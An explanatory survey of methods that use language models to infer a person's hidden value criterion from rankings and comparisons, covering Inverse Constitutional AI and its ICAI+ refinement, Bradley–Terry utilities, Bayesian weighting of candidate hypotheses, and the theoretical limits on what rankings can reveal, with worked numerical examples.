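# Inferring a hidden value criterion from rankings with a language model: what the methods recover and where they fail

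## Rankings, hidden criteria and written descriptions

Inferring a value criterion from rankings means working out what a person was looking for from the options they chose. Statisticians have done this with numerical models for about a century. More recently, researchers have also used large language models, which can state the criterion in ordinary sentences that a person can read, test against further choices and correct.

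A language model can be given pairs of answers, with the one a person preferred marked in each pair, and asked to infer what that person wants from an answer without being told their reasons. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) applied a similar approach to groups of people in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people judged answers from 21 language models. Participants born in one region liked the answers of Mistral-7b, a small open model, more than other participants did, and the dataset's creators had given no concrete explanation. Findeis and colleagues took 30 choices in which this group had picked Mistral-7b over a rival and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write short rules to account for them. The rules suggested that the group wanted concise answers. For a second group, which disliked the answers of Llama-2-7b, GPT-4o often wrote rules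 favoring more detail.

A *comparison* is one observed choice between two options. A *ranking* puts several options in order and amounts to one comparison for each pair, so ranking five answers gives ten comparisons. The *criterion* is whatever makes a person rank one option above another. It is *latent* when an observer sees only the rankings, whether or not the person can put it into words. A *description* is the text in which a language model states the criterion it has inferred. Most descriptions consist of *principles*, which are single sentences such as "select the more polite answer". A short list of principles is a *constitution*.

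### What an order leaves out

A ranking is ordinal, meaning that it gives only the positions of the options. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) describes each entry in such a dataset as a choice without its rationale. The rationale is hard to infer because any two options differ in many ways. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes and a liberal arts focus, but the choice fits equally well with a taste for names early in the alphabet. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses this example to explain why people find the inference easy and statistical models find it hard. People already know what students tend to care about, while a standard model treats every difference between the two options as an equally plausible cause. Alphabetical position would be a *confound*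 if it varied together with class size across the student's choices, because it would then predict the same choices as the true criterion.

A ranking also doesn't show how strong each preference is, or whether there is a preference at all. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, imagine someone who wants protection from rain and can take an umbrella, a raincoat, a jacket, a laptop or keys. The umbrella and the raincoat are equally good, the jacket comes next, and the laptop and the keys are equally useless. If this person has to give a strict ranking, they might answer raincoat, umbrella, jacket, laptop, keys. Two of the ten comparisons in that list (raincoat over umbrella, laptop over keys) reflect no preference, but the ranking doesn't distinguish them from the other eight. It also doesn't show that the step from jacket to laptop is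 surely the largest. A language model that has to explain why the raincoat ranked above the umbrella may well give a spurious reason.

One remedy is to collect cardinal feedback, which records how strongly a person prefers an option as well as which option they prefer. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for this approach and reports higher preference ratings for models trained on such feedback. However, plain choices are still the common form of data.

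### The Bradley–Terry model

Repetition can bring some of the strength back. People are not perfectly consistent, and they waver more between options that are close in value than between options that are far apart. The Bradley–Terry model turns this regularity into a formula. It gives each option a number u, its utility, and sets the probability that a person picks A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

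Suppose answer A has utility 2 and answer B has utility 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of choosing A is 1/1.37, or 0.73. Equal utilities give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The same formula can be reversed to estimate utilities from choices. If a person picks A in 73 trials out of 100, the best estimate of the difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the difference matters, so utilities of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as 2 and 1. If the person picks A every time, the data can't determine the size of the difference, because a larger one always fits slightly better.

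Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to rate players in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. The Plackett–Luce model extends it to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, first from all the options and then from those that remain, with each option's chance proportional to exp(u). If answers A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, the order A, B, C has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. Both models assume that a single scale underlies all the choices, so neither can represent someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

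### Scores and sentences

Estimating a separate utility for each answer is of little use when every new question brings new answers. A *reward model* is a neural network that instead computes the utility from the text of the question and answer. Training adjusts the network until its utilities, put through the Bradley–Terry formula, fit the recorded choices. The network can then score answers that nobody has compared. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of shaping a chatbot after its initial training, uses these scores to train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers.

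A reward model might give 2 to a concise answer and 1 to a rambling one, but the scores don't show whether the concise answer did better because of its brevity, its politeness or its opening line. Users therefore can't inspect or contest the inference. A written description lets them do both. If it reads "select the more concise answer" and a person wants concision only in replies to simple questions, they can rewrite the sentence. With an ordinary reward model, they can only supply more comparisons and hope that the network learns the distinction. Wojtowicz and colleagues combine the two approaches by attaching plain-language labels to directions in a preference model's numerical space, so that a person's corrections to the words also change the numbers.

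A short list of principles is easy to read, but it simplifies how the person judged, and Findeis and colleagues grant that a black-box reward model may serve better where accuracy matters most. Clifford and colleagues point out that the list also leaves conflicts between its principles unresolved. If it favours both correctness and brevity, it does not settle what to do when the correct answer is the long one, so something else has to turn the list into choices. They call this component the *executor*. It may be a language model that has the list in its prompt, or a simple majority vote among the principles. The way it resolves conflicts becomes part of the criterion in effect, so a person who reads only the list can easily mistake it for the whole rule.

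### Where the approach comes from

Written lists of principles entered AI training as a way to steer models. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless using about ten plain-language principles and no human labels for harmful answers. The assistant first criticised and rewrote its own answers against a principle. A model then judged which of two answers better satisfied a principle, and these judgements replaced human comparisons about harm in the rest of the training. One motive was legibility, since RLHF typically draws on tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and summarise. Bai and colleagues chose the word "constitution" partly to point out that every deployed system follows some set of principles, even if they stay hidden. That remark implies an inverse problem, extracting the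 principles contained in a set of comparisons, which a language model might be able to do. In 2024 Findeis and colleagues posed this task, under the name "inverse constitutional AI", as a search for the list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the recorded choices as possible. They built a procedure that proposes candidate principles and keeps those that help. Kostolansky set out a problem of the same name at about the same time, and with Manyika proposed a variant that refines the principles over several rounds.

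The technique of having one model propose explanations and another check them predates both. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used it to describe how two collections of text differ. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, five samples from each collection and had it complete a sentence about the difference. A second model tested each candidate sentence on 400 random pairs of texts and ranked the candidates. Each system had five attempts at each of 54 tasks for which people had already written the answer. A mid-sized GPT-3 with no special training and no checking step came close to the human answer on 7% of the tasks. Training and checking raised this to 61%, and the largest GPT-3 reached 76%. A follow-up by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*,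 added a stated goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, to keep the search on relevant differences. Chosen and rejected answers also form two collections, so the method carries over to comparisons fairly directly, although comparisons also record which answer lost to which.

### Three meanings of "recovered"

When a study reports that a model recovered someone's criterion, the word can stand for three quite different achievements.

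The least demanding is *predictive*, meaning that choices derived from the description match the person's choices on *held-out comparisons*, which researchers withhold from the model while it writes the description. The usual measure is *reconstruction accuracy*, the share of comparisons on which the derived choice matches the recorded one. Guessing scores 50%. It is useful to report *coverage* as well, the share of comparisons to which a principle applies at all, since a principle about numbered lists can be right wherever it applies and still not apply to most pairs. Researchers need held-out data because a model given thirty choices can often find some rule that fits them. The PRISM example had too few comparisons to set any aside, so the finding about brevity summarises the thirty choices, and the experiment did not test whether it would predict further ones.

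Recovery in the *semantic* sense requires that the description mean the same as the true criterion. Checking this requires knowing the true criterion, so researchers often choose a rule, generate the rankings from it and check whether the model's description matches the rule. High accuracy is not enough, because a confound can predict the rankings just as well. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues gave a separate grade to descriptions that correlate strongly with the right answer but differ in meaning, such as "people need shelter" when the right answer was that there had been an earthquake. On seven of the 54 tasks, the best description from their best system was a correlate of this kind. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues built confounds into their test problems. One collection might hold English texts, mostly about sport, and the other French texts, mostly about art, with the stated goal of finding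 the difference in topic. "Is in English" is then the wrong answer even though it separates the two collections perfectly, while the right answer, "is about sport", separates them only in part.

A description is correct in the *causal* sense if the feature it names drives the choice, so that changing that feature alone flips the choice. To test this for the PRISM group, one could take a pair in which the concise answer won, pad that answer without changing its content or tone, and ask the same people again. If they now prefer the other answer, brevity drove their original choice. A record of past choices does not contain this experiment, and Findeis and colleagues state explicitly that their method shows only correlation. Some of the constitutions they extracted from AlpacaEval, another collection of human judgements, included an instruction to prefer verbose or redundant answers. Probably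 few annotators wanted redundancy, and longer answers may have contained more of what they did want.

A real cause can fail the flip test. In the earlier example, where the answers have utilities 2 and 1, suppose that concision contributes 0.4 to the winner's utility. Padding the winner then narrows the gap to 0.6 and lowers its chance of being chosen from 0.73 to 0.65, so most people would still pick it. The test therefore works best on pairs that are otherwise close, or with enough repetitions to detect a shift in the proportions.

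When researchers plant a criterion, the semantic and causal senses nearly coincide, because the researchers' rule produced the rankings. With people, the two senses can differ. The only text available for checking a description is usually somebody's account of the choices, and a person may sincerely cite accuracy while choosing by tone. A description can also name one real cause of a person's choices and omit several others. It would then pass the flip test for that feature but leave out much of the criterion.

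## How a language model proposes, tests and revises a criterion

A language model that reads one comparison can usually suggest several reasons for the preference. Most will be wrong or will fit few other comparisons, so the results depend heavily on how a method tests these guesses and what it does with those that fail. The *proposer* is the model that writes candidate principles from comparisons. The *annotator* is the model that takes one principle and one comparison and judges whether the principle favours the first option, favours the second, or does not apply. The same model often does both jobs under different prompts.

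### The Inverse Constitutional AI algorithm

In symbols, the goal that Findeis and colleagues set for Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) is:

c* = arg max agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here c is a constitution, |c| is the number of principles in it, p_o is the set of recorded choices, and p_M(c) is the set of choices that a language model M makes with c in its prompt. Agreement is the reconstruction accuracy. The limit n matters because an unlimited list could hold a separate principle written for each comparison, and would then match all the choices without summarising them. Findeis and colleagues chose n = 5 after trying several values on rankings that they had generated from three principles of their own. Accuracy improved up to five principles and changed little after that. The formula also depends on M, so the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

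The algorithm can't search every possible list of sentences, so it approximates the best one in five steps. In the first step, generation, the proposer receives the comparisons one at a time, with the winner marked, and writes principles that would explain each result. By default it answers two prompts per comparison and gives several principles for each. The prompts are worded differently because the wording affects whether the principles are broad or narrow, and whether they name something to seek or to avoid.

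This produces a large pool with many near-duplicates, which the next two steps thin out. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. A standard clustering method (k-means) sorts the sentences into groups, and the algorithm draws one sentence at random from each group. In the configuration Clifford and colleagues ran, this cut 400 candidates to 100.

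The fourth step tests the surviving principles. The annotator votes on every comparison for each principle, and the algorithm counts how often the votes match the recorded choice, how often they contradict it and how often the principle does not apply. The annotator handles several principles in one prompt to save money, so its answer on one could influence its answer on the next. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it small for votes of this kind.

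The last step is filtering. The algorithm drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons and those that do not help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n. For N comparisons, this net score equals

N × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

where accuracy is the share of correct votes among the comparisons to which the principle applies. On the 648 comparisons of AlpacaEval, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to 12% of the pairs and was right on 73% of those, which gives a net score of about 37. A principle favouring overly long answers applied to 80% but was right on only 52%, for a net score of about 23. The list principle ranks higher even though it does not apply to most of the data.

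Testing and filtering contribute more than any other part of the method. Findeis and colleagues tried replacing these steps with a random choice of principles from the groups. One of their datasets was AlpacaEval with every recorded choice reversed, so that GPT-4o could not succeed by following its own preferences. On that dataset, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 66% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Removing duplicates mattered less, and accuracy on the same dataset rose to 70% without that step, perhaps because repeating an instruction that went against the model's preferences helped to override them.

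The stated objective applies to the list as a whole, but the filter scores each principle alone, so two phrasings of one idea can both score well and take up two of the five places. Findeis and colleagues offer a second round of clustering as an optional remedy. Clifford and colleagues instead build the list greedily, adding at each step the principle that most improves a majority vote on the training comparisons. Their lists were more varied, but held-out accuracy was about the same as with the simpler ranking. The principles are also applied differently in testing and in use. During testing, each principle produces a separate vote, whereas in the finished system a model reads the whole list and makes one choice, and it may give a high-scoring principle little weight.

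ICAI makes a single pass, in which the votes determine which principles stay but are never shown to the proposer. Suppose again that a person wants concision only in replies to simple questions. The proposer sees one comparison at a time and will probably write "select the more concise answer". The annotator may judge this principle correct on 60% of the pairs, and the filter will then keep or drop it. No step examines what the failures have in common. Findeis and colleagues tried showing the proposer five comparisons at once, which might reveal a pattern earlier, but this raised accuracy on two of their four test datasets and lowered it on the other two.

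### Rewriting principles from their failures

Clifford and colleagues add the missing return path in a procedure called ICAI+, published in June 2026. It changes only how the algorithm finds principles. It takes 100 training comparisons as a calibration set and has the proposer write a pool of candidates. The annotator then works through the calibration set while the program keeps a running coverage and accuracy for each candidate. With GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, the rules were these:

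1. Once the annotator has judged more than 50 comparisons, discard a principle that applies to fewer than 2% of them.
2. Once a principle has applied more than four times, discard it if its accuracy is below 55%.
3. If its accuracy lies between 55% and 65%, collect a few comparisons on which it succeeded and a few on which it failed, and have the proposer rewrite it to be more general and less ambiguous. Put the new version into the pool, where it faces the same tests.
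4. Accept the principles that remain after 100 comparisons, and start again with new candidates until there are 50.

For DeepSeek v3.1, Clifford and colleagues allowed the coverage check after 20 comparisons but set the minimum coverage at 4%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on AlpacaEval, they raised the two accuracy thresholds to 60% and 70%.

In the example about concision, the proposer would now see that the concise answer won on some simple questions and lost on some hard ones, so it could write "select the more concise answer when the question is simple". Many ICAI+ principles have this form. One favours concrete details about a product's features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". But some of the added conditions change very little. Another principle favours accurate, actionable instructions unless their correctness is the main concern, in which case it puts accuracy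 first.

The thresholds reduce cost by making the tests less thorough, and small samples make some of the decisions unreliable. A principle can be eliminated for inaccuracy as early as its fifth applicable vote. One that is right 70% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-six chance of getting at most two of its first five votes right, which would eliminate it. A principle no better than a coin toss has an even chance of passing the same check. Under the rules as Clifford and colleagues print them, a principle that applies to only two, three or four of the 100 comparisons is never tested for accuracy, so it could enter the pool even if it is wrong every time. The greedy selection that follows uses all the training comparisons to pick 30 of the 50 principles, so it can still leave such a principle out.

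The program tests each rewritten criterion on a calibration set that includes the failures that prompted the rewrite. A condition tailored to those few cases will therefore look better than it is, and only a test on the held-out comparisons, which ICAI+ does not use until the end, can reveal this.

ICAI+ uses more model calls than ICAI to propose principles and fewer to test them. In these experiments, an ICAI run used about 100 calls to find principles and 10,000 to annotate them, while an ICAI+ run used roughly 2,000 and 5,000. Held-out accuracy rose by only about one percentage point when a language model applied the finished list. Rewriting principles does seem to help more than discarding alone. In a separate test, majority votes among ten rewritten principles reproduced more choices than votes among ten that had passed the filter unchanged.

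First guesses also fail in systems that work from richer records. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes PREFINE, which infers a user's preferences from earlier sessions with an assistant and has a verifier accept each hypothesis or send it back for revision. As sessions accumulated, the verifier's acceptance of first attempts rose from 39% to about 74% and then levelled off. Acceptance after revision rose from 84% to 95%. In a hand-checked sample of 575 rejected attempts, 64% were rejected because the evidence was too thin or the hypothesis was too specific. More data evidently did not remove the need for checking. However, these figures measure only acceptance by the verifier, which can accept a false hypothesis.

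### Revising numbers instead of sentences

A loop can also revise the weights of a utility function. Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, use this approach to pick one item from a list too long for a person to read, such as 4,938 possible exam timetables for a university. Their LISTEN-U algorithm assumes that utility is a weighted sum of an item's numerical attributes:

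u(s) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_d s_d

The program rescales each attribute to run from 0 to 1. The person describes their priorities in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into initial weights. The program scores every item and finds the one with the highest utility. The model then receives that item in full, with its real prices and times, along with the current weights. It criticises the item in light of the stated priorities and proposes new weights, and the cycle repeats.

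Suppose a student is choosing between two flights. On the rescaled attributes, flight A has price 0.2 and duration 0.9, and flight B has price 0.6 and duration 0.3. With a weight of −0.5 on each attribute, A scores −0.55 and B scores −0.45, so B comes first. Given that the student is short of money, the model flags B's fare as too high and changes the weights to −0.7 for price and −0.3 for duration. Now A scores −0.41 and B scores −0.51, so A comes first.

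Weights settle conflicts that a plain list of principles leaves open, because they set how much extra travel time a given saving is worth. Applying them doesn't require a language model, so the program can score thousands of items with very little computation. But every relevant attribute must already exist as a number, and a weighted sum cannot express a firm limit such as "nothing over $200". When Jovine and colleagues added a strict budget and some required features to a task about choosing headphones, LISTEN-U did clearly worse. Their other algorithm, LISTEN-T, still performed well. It uses no formula and instead has a language model pick a winner from each of several random batches, then choose among the winners.

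Jovine and colleagues propose a measure called concordance to predict when weights will work. They draw 1,000 sets of weights at random and count the share that put the human expert's favourite item first. The added headphone requirements cut this share from 0.232 to 0.053, in line with the worse performance. But concordance predicts performance poorly across tasks. LISTEN-U achieved the best result of any method on exam timetabling, which had the lowest concordance, 0.001, but failed on a flight search with a concordance of 0.003. A low value means that few weightings select the expert's favourite, often simply because the list is long, but some weighting may still select it.

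LISTEN-U starts from a verbal statement and uses no human choices in its loop. The language model criticises each item on the person's behalf, and the experts' rankings serve only to grade the final pick. If the model misreads the statement, it can repeat the mistake in every round. To infer a criterion from rankings, a version of LISTEN-U would have to check its weights against actual choices, as ICAI+ does with its principles.

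*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combines words and numbers in this way. It describes the features in ordinary language but learns their weights from a person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula. When the options are texts, they must first be scored on each feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose system produces statements that users can edit, have a language model make about 30 pairwise judgements per option for each feature. The model judges every pair twice, once in each order. The system discards answers that change with the order, then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the rest. Some methods take their features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that picks out recurring patterns in a model's internal representation of text, so they don't rely on the proposer's guesses.

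### Keeping several weighted descriptions

LISTEN-U carries a single set of weights from one round to the next. A loop that works in text can similarly carry a single description and rewrite it after each choice. This takes little compute and is easy to read, but it keeps no record of how close the alternative descriptions came. Another design keeps several complete descriptions, called hypotheses, and weights each by the probability that it is the true criterion. After every choice, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of that choice under the hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the weights again sum to 1.

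Suppose a person compares a chatbot's answers using exactly one of three candidate criteria, "shorter", "more accurate" or "politer", and follows it 90% of the time. Before the person makes any choices, the candidates' weights, known as priors, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively.

In round 1, the person chooses an answer that is shorter and more accurate than the other but less polite. The probability of this choice was 0.9 under "shorter", 0.9 under "more accurate" and 0.1 under "politer". Multiplying each criterion's previous weight by its probability gives 0.45, 0.27 and 0.02. Dividing these by their total, 0.74, gives the new weights (the posteriors), which are 0.608, 0.365 and 0.027.

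In round 2, the longer answer is both more accurate and more polite, and the person chooses it. This choice has a probability of 0.1 under the "shorter" hypothesis and 0.9 under each of the others.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the choice in round 1 | Weight after round 1 | Probability of the choice in round 2 | Weight after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.608 | 0.1 | 0.147 |
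| More accurate | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.365 | 0.9 | 0.794 |
| Politer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.9 | 0.059 |

Round 1 raised the probability of "shorter" only because it lowered that of "politer". The odds between "shorter" and "more accurate" stayed at 5 to 3 because length and accuracy were confounded in that pair, and a hundred more pairs of the same kind would not have changed them. Until round 2, the preference for "shorter" over "more accurate" came entirely from the priors.

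A loop that keeps one description would probably have held "shorter" after round 1, and the choice in round 2 would have contradicted it. If the loop then used only the new choice to revise its description, accuracy and politeness would fit equally well. The weighted version gives accuracy more than 13 times the weight of politeness, because the weights still reflect the failure of "politer" in round 1. A loop with one description can recover this information by storing every comparison and checking each rewrite against all of them, which takes more computation as comparisons accumulate.

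The 90% assumption also prevents one careless choice from permanently ruling out the true criterion. At 100%, round 1 would have reduced the probability of "politer" to zero, round 2 would have done the same to "shorter", and no later choice could have raised either again. *Preference Construction* (2025), which applies the same reasoning to numerical utility models, gives this protection as a main reason for spreading probability over all candidate models, including those that contradict some of the person's answers. Assuming too much noise, however, makes learning much slower. At 90%, each choice that separates two hypotheses changes the odds between them by a factor of 9, while at 60% the factor is 1.5.

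*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) draws its hypotheses from a language model and uses how often the model produces each one as the prior. The model then makes predictions with each hypothesis in its prompt. For classification tasks, a correct prediction is assigned a fixed high probability and an incorrect one a fixed low probability, like the 0.9 and 0.1 above. New predictions come from a weighted majority vote across the hypotheses, so the system doesn't need to select just one.

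*HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded version to track the preferences of chatbot users. A language model scores each answer as if a given hypothesis were true, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores into the probability of the user's choice. If the chosen answer scores just below its rival on politeness, the hypothesis that the user prefers politer answers loses a little weight. It loses more if the gap is wider.

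Bayes' rule can only move weight between hypotheses that are already present. If the person in the example wanted answers with examples in them, which none of the three hypotheses covers, the three weights would still sum to 1 and one would still be the largest. HyperTrace therefore keeps changing its five hypotheses. After each usable choice, a language model revises or replaces them, and the program updates their weights. When too few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program resamples, keeping those with more support. It then merges near-duplicates and fills the vacant places with hypotheses about features that the others don't cover. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), which infers yes-or-no rules, reduces the rewriting by having the language model change only the hypotheses that fit worst.

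Other differences between the methods tested weaken the evidence that several hypotheses work better than one. Shen and colleagues used GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, to compare HyperTrace with Dynamic Cheatsheet on the records of 50 PRISM participants. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a single summary of at most ten points and updates it after each choice. After 20 rounds, HyperTrace predicted 61% of choices and Dynamic Cheatsheet 54%. But HyperTrace also has a long-term memory that spans conversations, and a gate that skips choices that reveal little about preferences, which were nearly half of the PRISM rounds. With five weighted hypotheses but no long-term memory, it predicted 55%, and without the gate it predicted 51%, so removing either part eliminates most of its advantage over the single summary.

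### Choosing the next comparison

Weighted hypotheses have a further use when a system can decide what to ask. A comparison is useful if the hypotheses disagree about the answer, and most useful if the disagreement divides the weight fairly evenly. Entropy makes this precise. It measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, in bits, as

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and it falls to zero when one hypothesis has all the weight. The expected information of a comparison is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

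Before round 2 of the example, the three hypotheses had weights of 0.608, 0.365 and 0.027, with an entropy of 1.11 bits. The pair in round 2 separated "shorter" from the other two hypotheses, so the probability that the person would pick the shorter answer was 0.608 × 0.9 + 0.392 × 0.1, or 0.586. That choice would raise the weight of "shorter" to 0.933 and lower the entropy to 0.38 bits. The person would pick the longer answer with probability 0.414, which would lower the entropy to 0.91 bits. The expected entropy after the choice was therefore 0.60 bits, a reduction of about 0.51 bits. Because the person departs from the criterion 10% of the time, no single choice between two answers could reduce the entropy by more than 0.53 bits on average.

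A pair that separates only "politer" from the rest yields about 0.07 bits, because that hypothesis has a weight of 0.027 and the answer will most likely be what the system already predicts. A pair that isolates "more accurate" yields 0.50 bits, almost as much as the best pair, and a pair on which all three hypotheses agree yields nothing. These are averages, and a single answer can yield less. The choice in round 2 reduced the entropy by only 0.20 bits, although it overturned the leading hypothesis.

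A loop that keeps only its best guess cannot make this calculation, because it has no record of which alternatives are still plausible. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* gives this as a reason for tracking several hypotheses. Its system has a language model suggest experiments that would support or refute each hypothesis, then picks the one with the highest expected information. The calculation is useful because the models in that study, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5, were good at proposing and revising hypotheses but did not consistently beat random guessing when they proposed experiments themselves. Newer models may choose better.

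The ideal pair of examples may not exist, so a method may have to write it. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* first works out the most informative pair as two lists of feature values, then has a language model turn the lists into a question with two matching examples. This could introduce a new confound if, for instance, the model is supposed to vary only the length of an answer but also changes its tone.

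ICAI and ICAI+ work from choices that people have already made, so they cannot request new comparisons. If the shorter answer in a dataset is always the more accurate one too, ICAI+ cannot determine whether the person cared about brevity or accuracy, no matter how many times it rewrites its principles.

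## What rankings can determine in theory

The trouble with brevity and accuracy comes from the limits of rankings, not from a flaw in ICAI+. Some facts about a criterion don't affect the rankings, so no method can recover them from rankings alone, however capable its language model. Others can be recovered only with an added assumption or with more comparisons than many studies collect.

### A ranking leaves the size of each preference open

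Suppose a person ranks three answers A, B, C, and their utilities are 3, 2 and 1. Applying any strictly increasing function f to the utilities leaves the ranking unchanged, because f(u_A) > f(u_B) exactly when u_A > u_B. For example, cubing the utilities gives 27, 8 and 1, and the order is still A, B, C. Utilities of 3, 2 and −1,000 also fit this ranking.

The ranking fits all three sets of utilities equally well, but they can lead to different choices when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a chatbot can either give answer B or try something that produces A half the time and C half the time. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as B. With the cubes, it is worth 14, compared with 8 for B, so the chatbot should take the gamble. With the third set, it is worth −498.5, so the chatbot should avoid it.

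An observer can identify differences in utility if the person chooses repeatedly and the observer assumes a model of the noise, such as Bradley–Terry. The estimated differences then depend on the model. If the winner is chosen 73% of the time in one pair and 99.9% of the time in another, the second utility gap is 6.9 times the first under Bradley–Terry, but 5.0 times under the older Thurstone model, which assumes normally distributed noise. Ordinary data will seldom settle which model is right. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 88% of the time and Thurstone predicts 89%. Telling those two figures apart would take several thousand repetitions.

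Even with a correct noise model, rankings can determine only differences in total value, which includes the value of whatever the person expects to follow from the choice. Someone may pick a long answer because they enjoy detail or because it spares them a second question. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that separating the immediate reward from total value requires further restrictions, such as knowing the reward of one option in every situation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of setting the reward for choosing nothing to zero, and notes that a wrong model of the rewards biases the estimates.

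The form of the utility function is also an assumption, and assuming the wrong one can mislead even when the data include scores. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied how people combine ratings on several criteria into an overall score. They proved that if the true rule is not a weighted sum and the sample is unbalanced, fitting a weighted sum can reverse which criterion appears to matter more. Suppose an editor rejects any answer with a serious error and prefers shorter answers among the rest. If almost every answer in the data is free of serious errors, the fitted weight on accuracy may be tiny, although to the editor one serious error outweighs any saving in length. Such rules seem common. In interviews about kidney allocation that Kitch and Shah cite, 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. The reversal is a worst case, though. On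 Tripadvisor hotel ratings, their more flexible method predicted overall scores better than a weighted sum, but the gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings.

### Comparisons can't separate features that move together

The table describes three answers to the same question.

| Answer | Words | Factual errors | Opens with a greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 200 | 1 | Yes |
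| C | 300 | 2 | Yes |

A person ranks them A, B, C. "Select the shorter answer" gives this order, and so does "select the more accurate answer". To see how deep the problem goes, suppose that utility is a weighted sum in which each 100 words costs w₁, each error costs w₂ and a greeting adds w₃. The differences are then

u_A − u_B = w₁ + w₂

u_B − u_C = w₁ + w₂

u_A − u_C = 2(w₁ + w₂)

The choice probabilities depend only on w₁ + w₂, so more comparisons of these answers can determine only that sum. A person who cares only about length (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) makes each choice with the same probability as one who cares only about errors (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1). So does a person who slightly likes errors but strongly dislikes length (w₁ = 1.5, w₂ = −0.5). The weight on greetings cancels out, so it could have any value.

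Held-out comparisons from the same source can't distinguish the two descriptions, because both score equally well on them. A feature that never varies is even easier to miss, because people looking at the data have no reason to ask about it. If every answer in a dataset is polite, a person who would reject any rude answer can't be told apart from one who doesn't care about politeness.

To separate the features, we need a pair in which they favor different answers. An answer D with 150 words and two errors is shorter than B but less accurate, and the difference u_D − u_B is 0.5w₁ − w₂. Someone who cares only about length would pick D, and someone who cares only about errors would pick B. But a person who picks B may still care about length. Unless the choice was a slip, it shows only that one more error matters more to them than 50 extra words.

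A whole description can likewise fit some pairs and fail on others. The rain example from Karnysheva and colleagues also includes an agent that only sorts items into useful (raincoat, umbrella) and useless (the rest). It chooses the umbrella over the jacket, as the user does, but has no preference between the jacket and keys, although the user clearly wants the jacket. This agent would get a perfect score on a dataset with only the umbrella and the jacket.

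### A ranking of ten options carries at most 21.8 bits

A ranking of n options picks out one of n! possible orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so it carries at most log₂(n!) bits of information on average. It carries less if some orders were more likely than others beforehand. The limit is 2.6 bits for three options (log₂ 6) and 21.8 bits for ten (log₂ 3,628,800).

A ranking of ten options gives 45 pairwise comparisons. Independent yes-or-no answers to those comparisons could carry 45 bits, but a ranking carries less than half of that because many of its comparisons follow from others. If A ranks above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. A study that reports 45 comparisons per person may therefore have collected much less evidence than 45 independent answers would provide. If ties are allowed, a ranking can carry up to 26.6 bits, because ten options then have about 102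 million possible orders.

There are about 83 billion ways to pick five principles from a pool of 400, so identifying one list takes 36.3 bits. A ranking of ten options has only 3.6 million possible outcomes, too few to identify the list. Two rankings could be enough, but only if they contained no noise and the options divided the lists almost perfectly. For a person who is consistent 90% of the time, each comparison gives at most 0.53 bits, as calculated earlier, so identifying the list takes at least roughly 70 comparisons.

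Many of those lists would lead to nearly identical choices. Any of these is adequate for prediction, but claiming to have found the right wording requires distinguishing among them.

### Pooled choices hide strength and context

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B to A by 10 units. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins with 60%, but B is better on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. The votes would still be 60 to 40 if the minority's preference were 100 times stronger than the majority's, so the average difference in utility can't be recovered from the votes alone. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to them gives A an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

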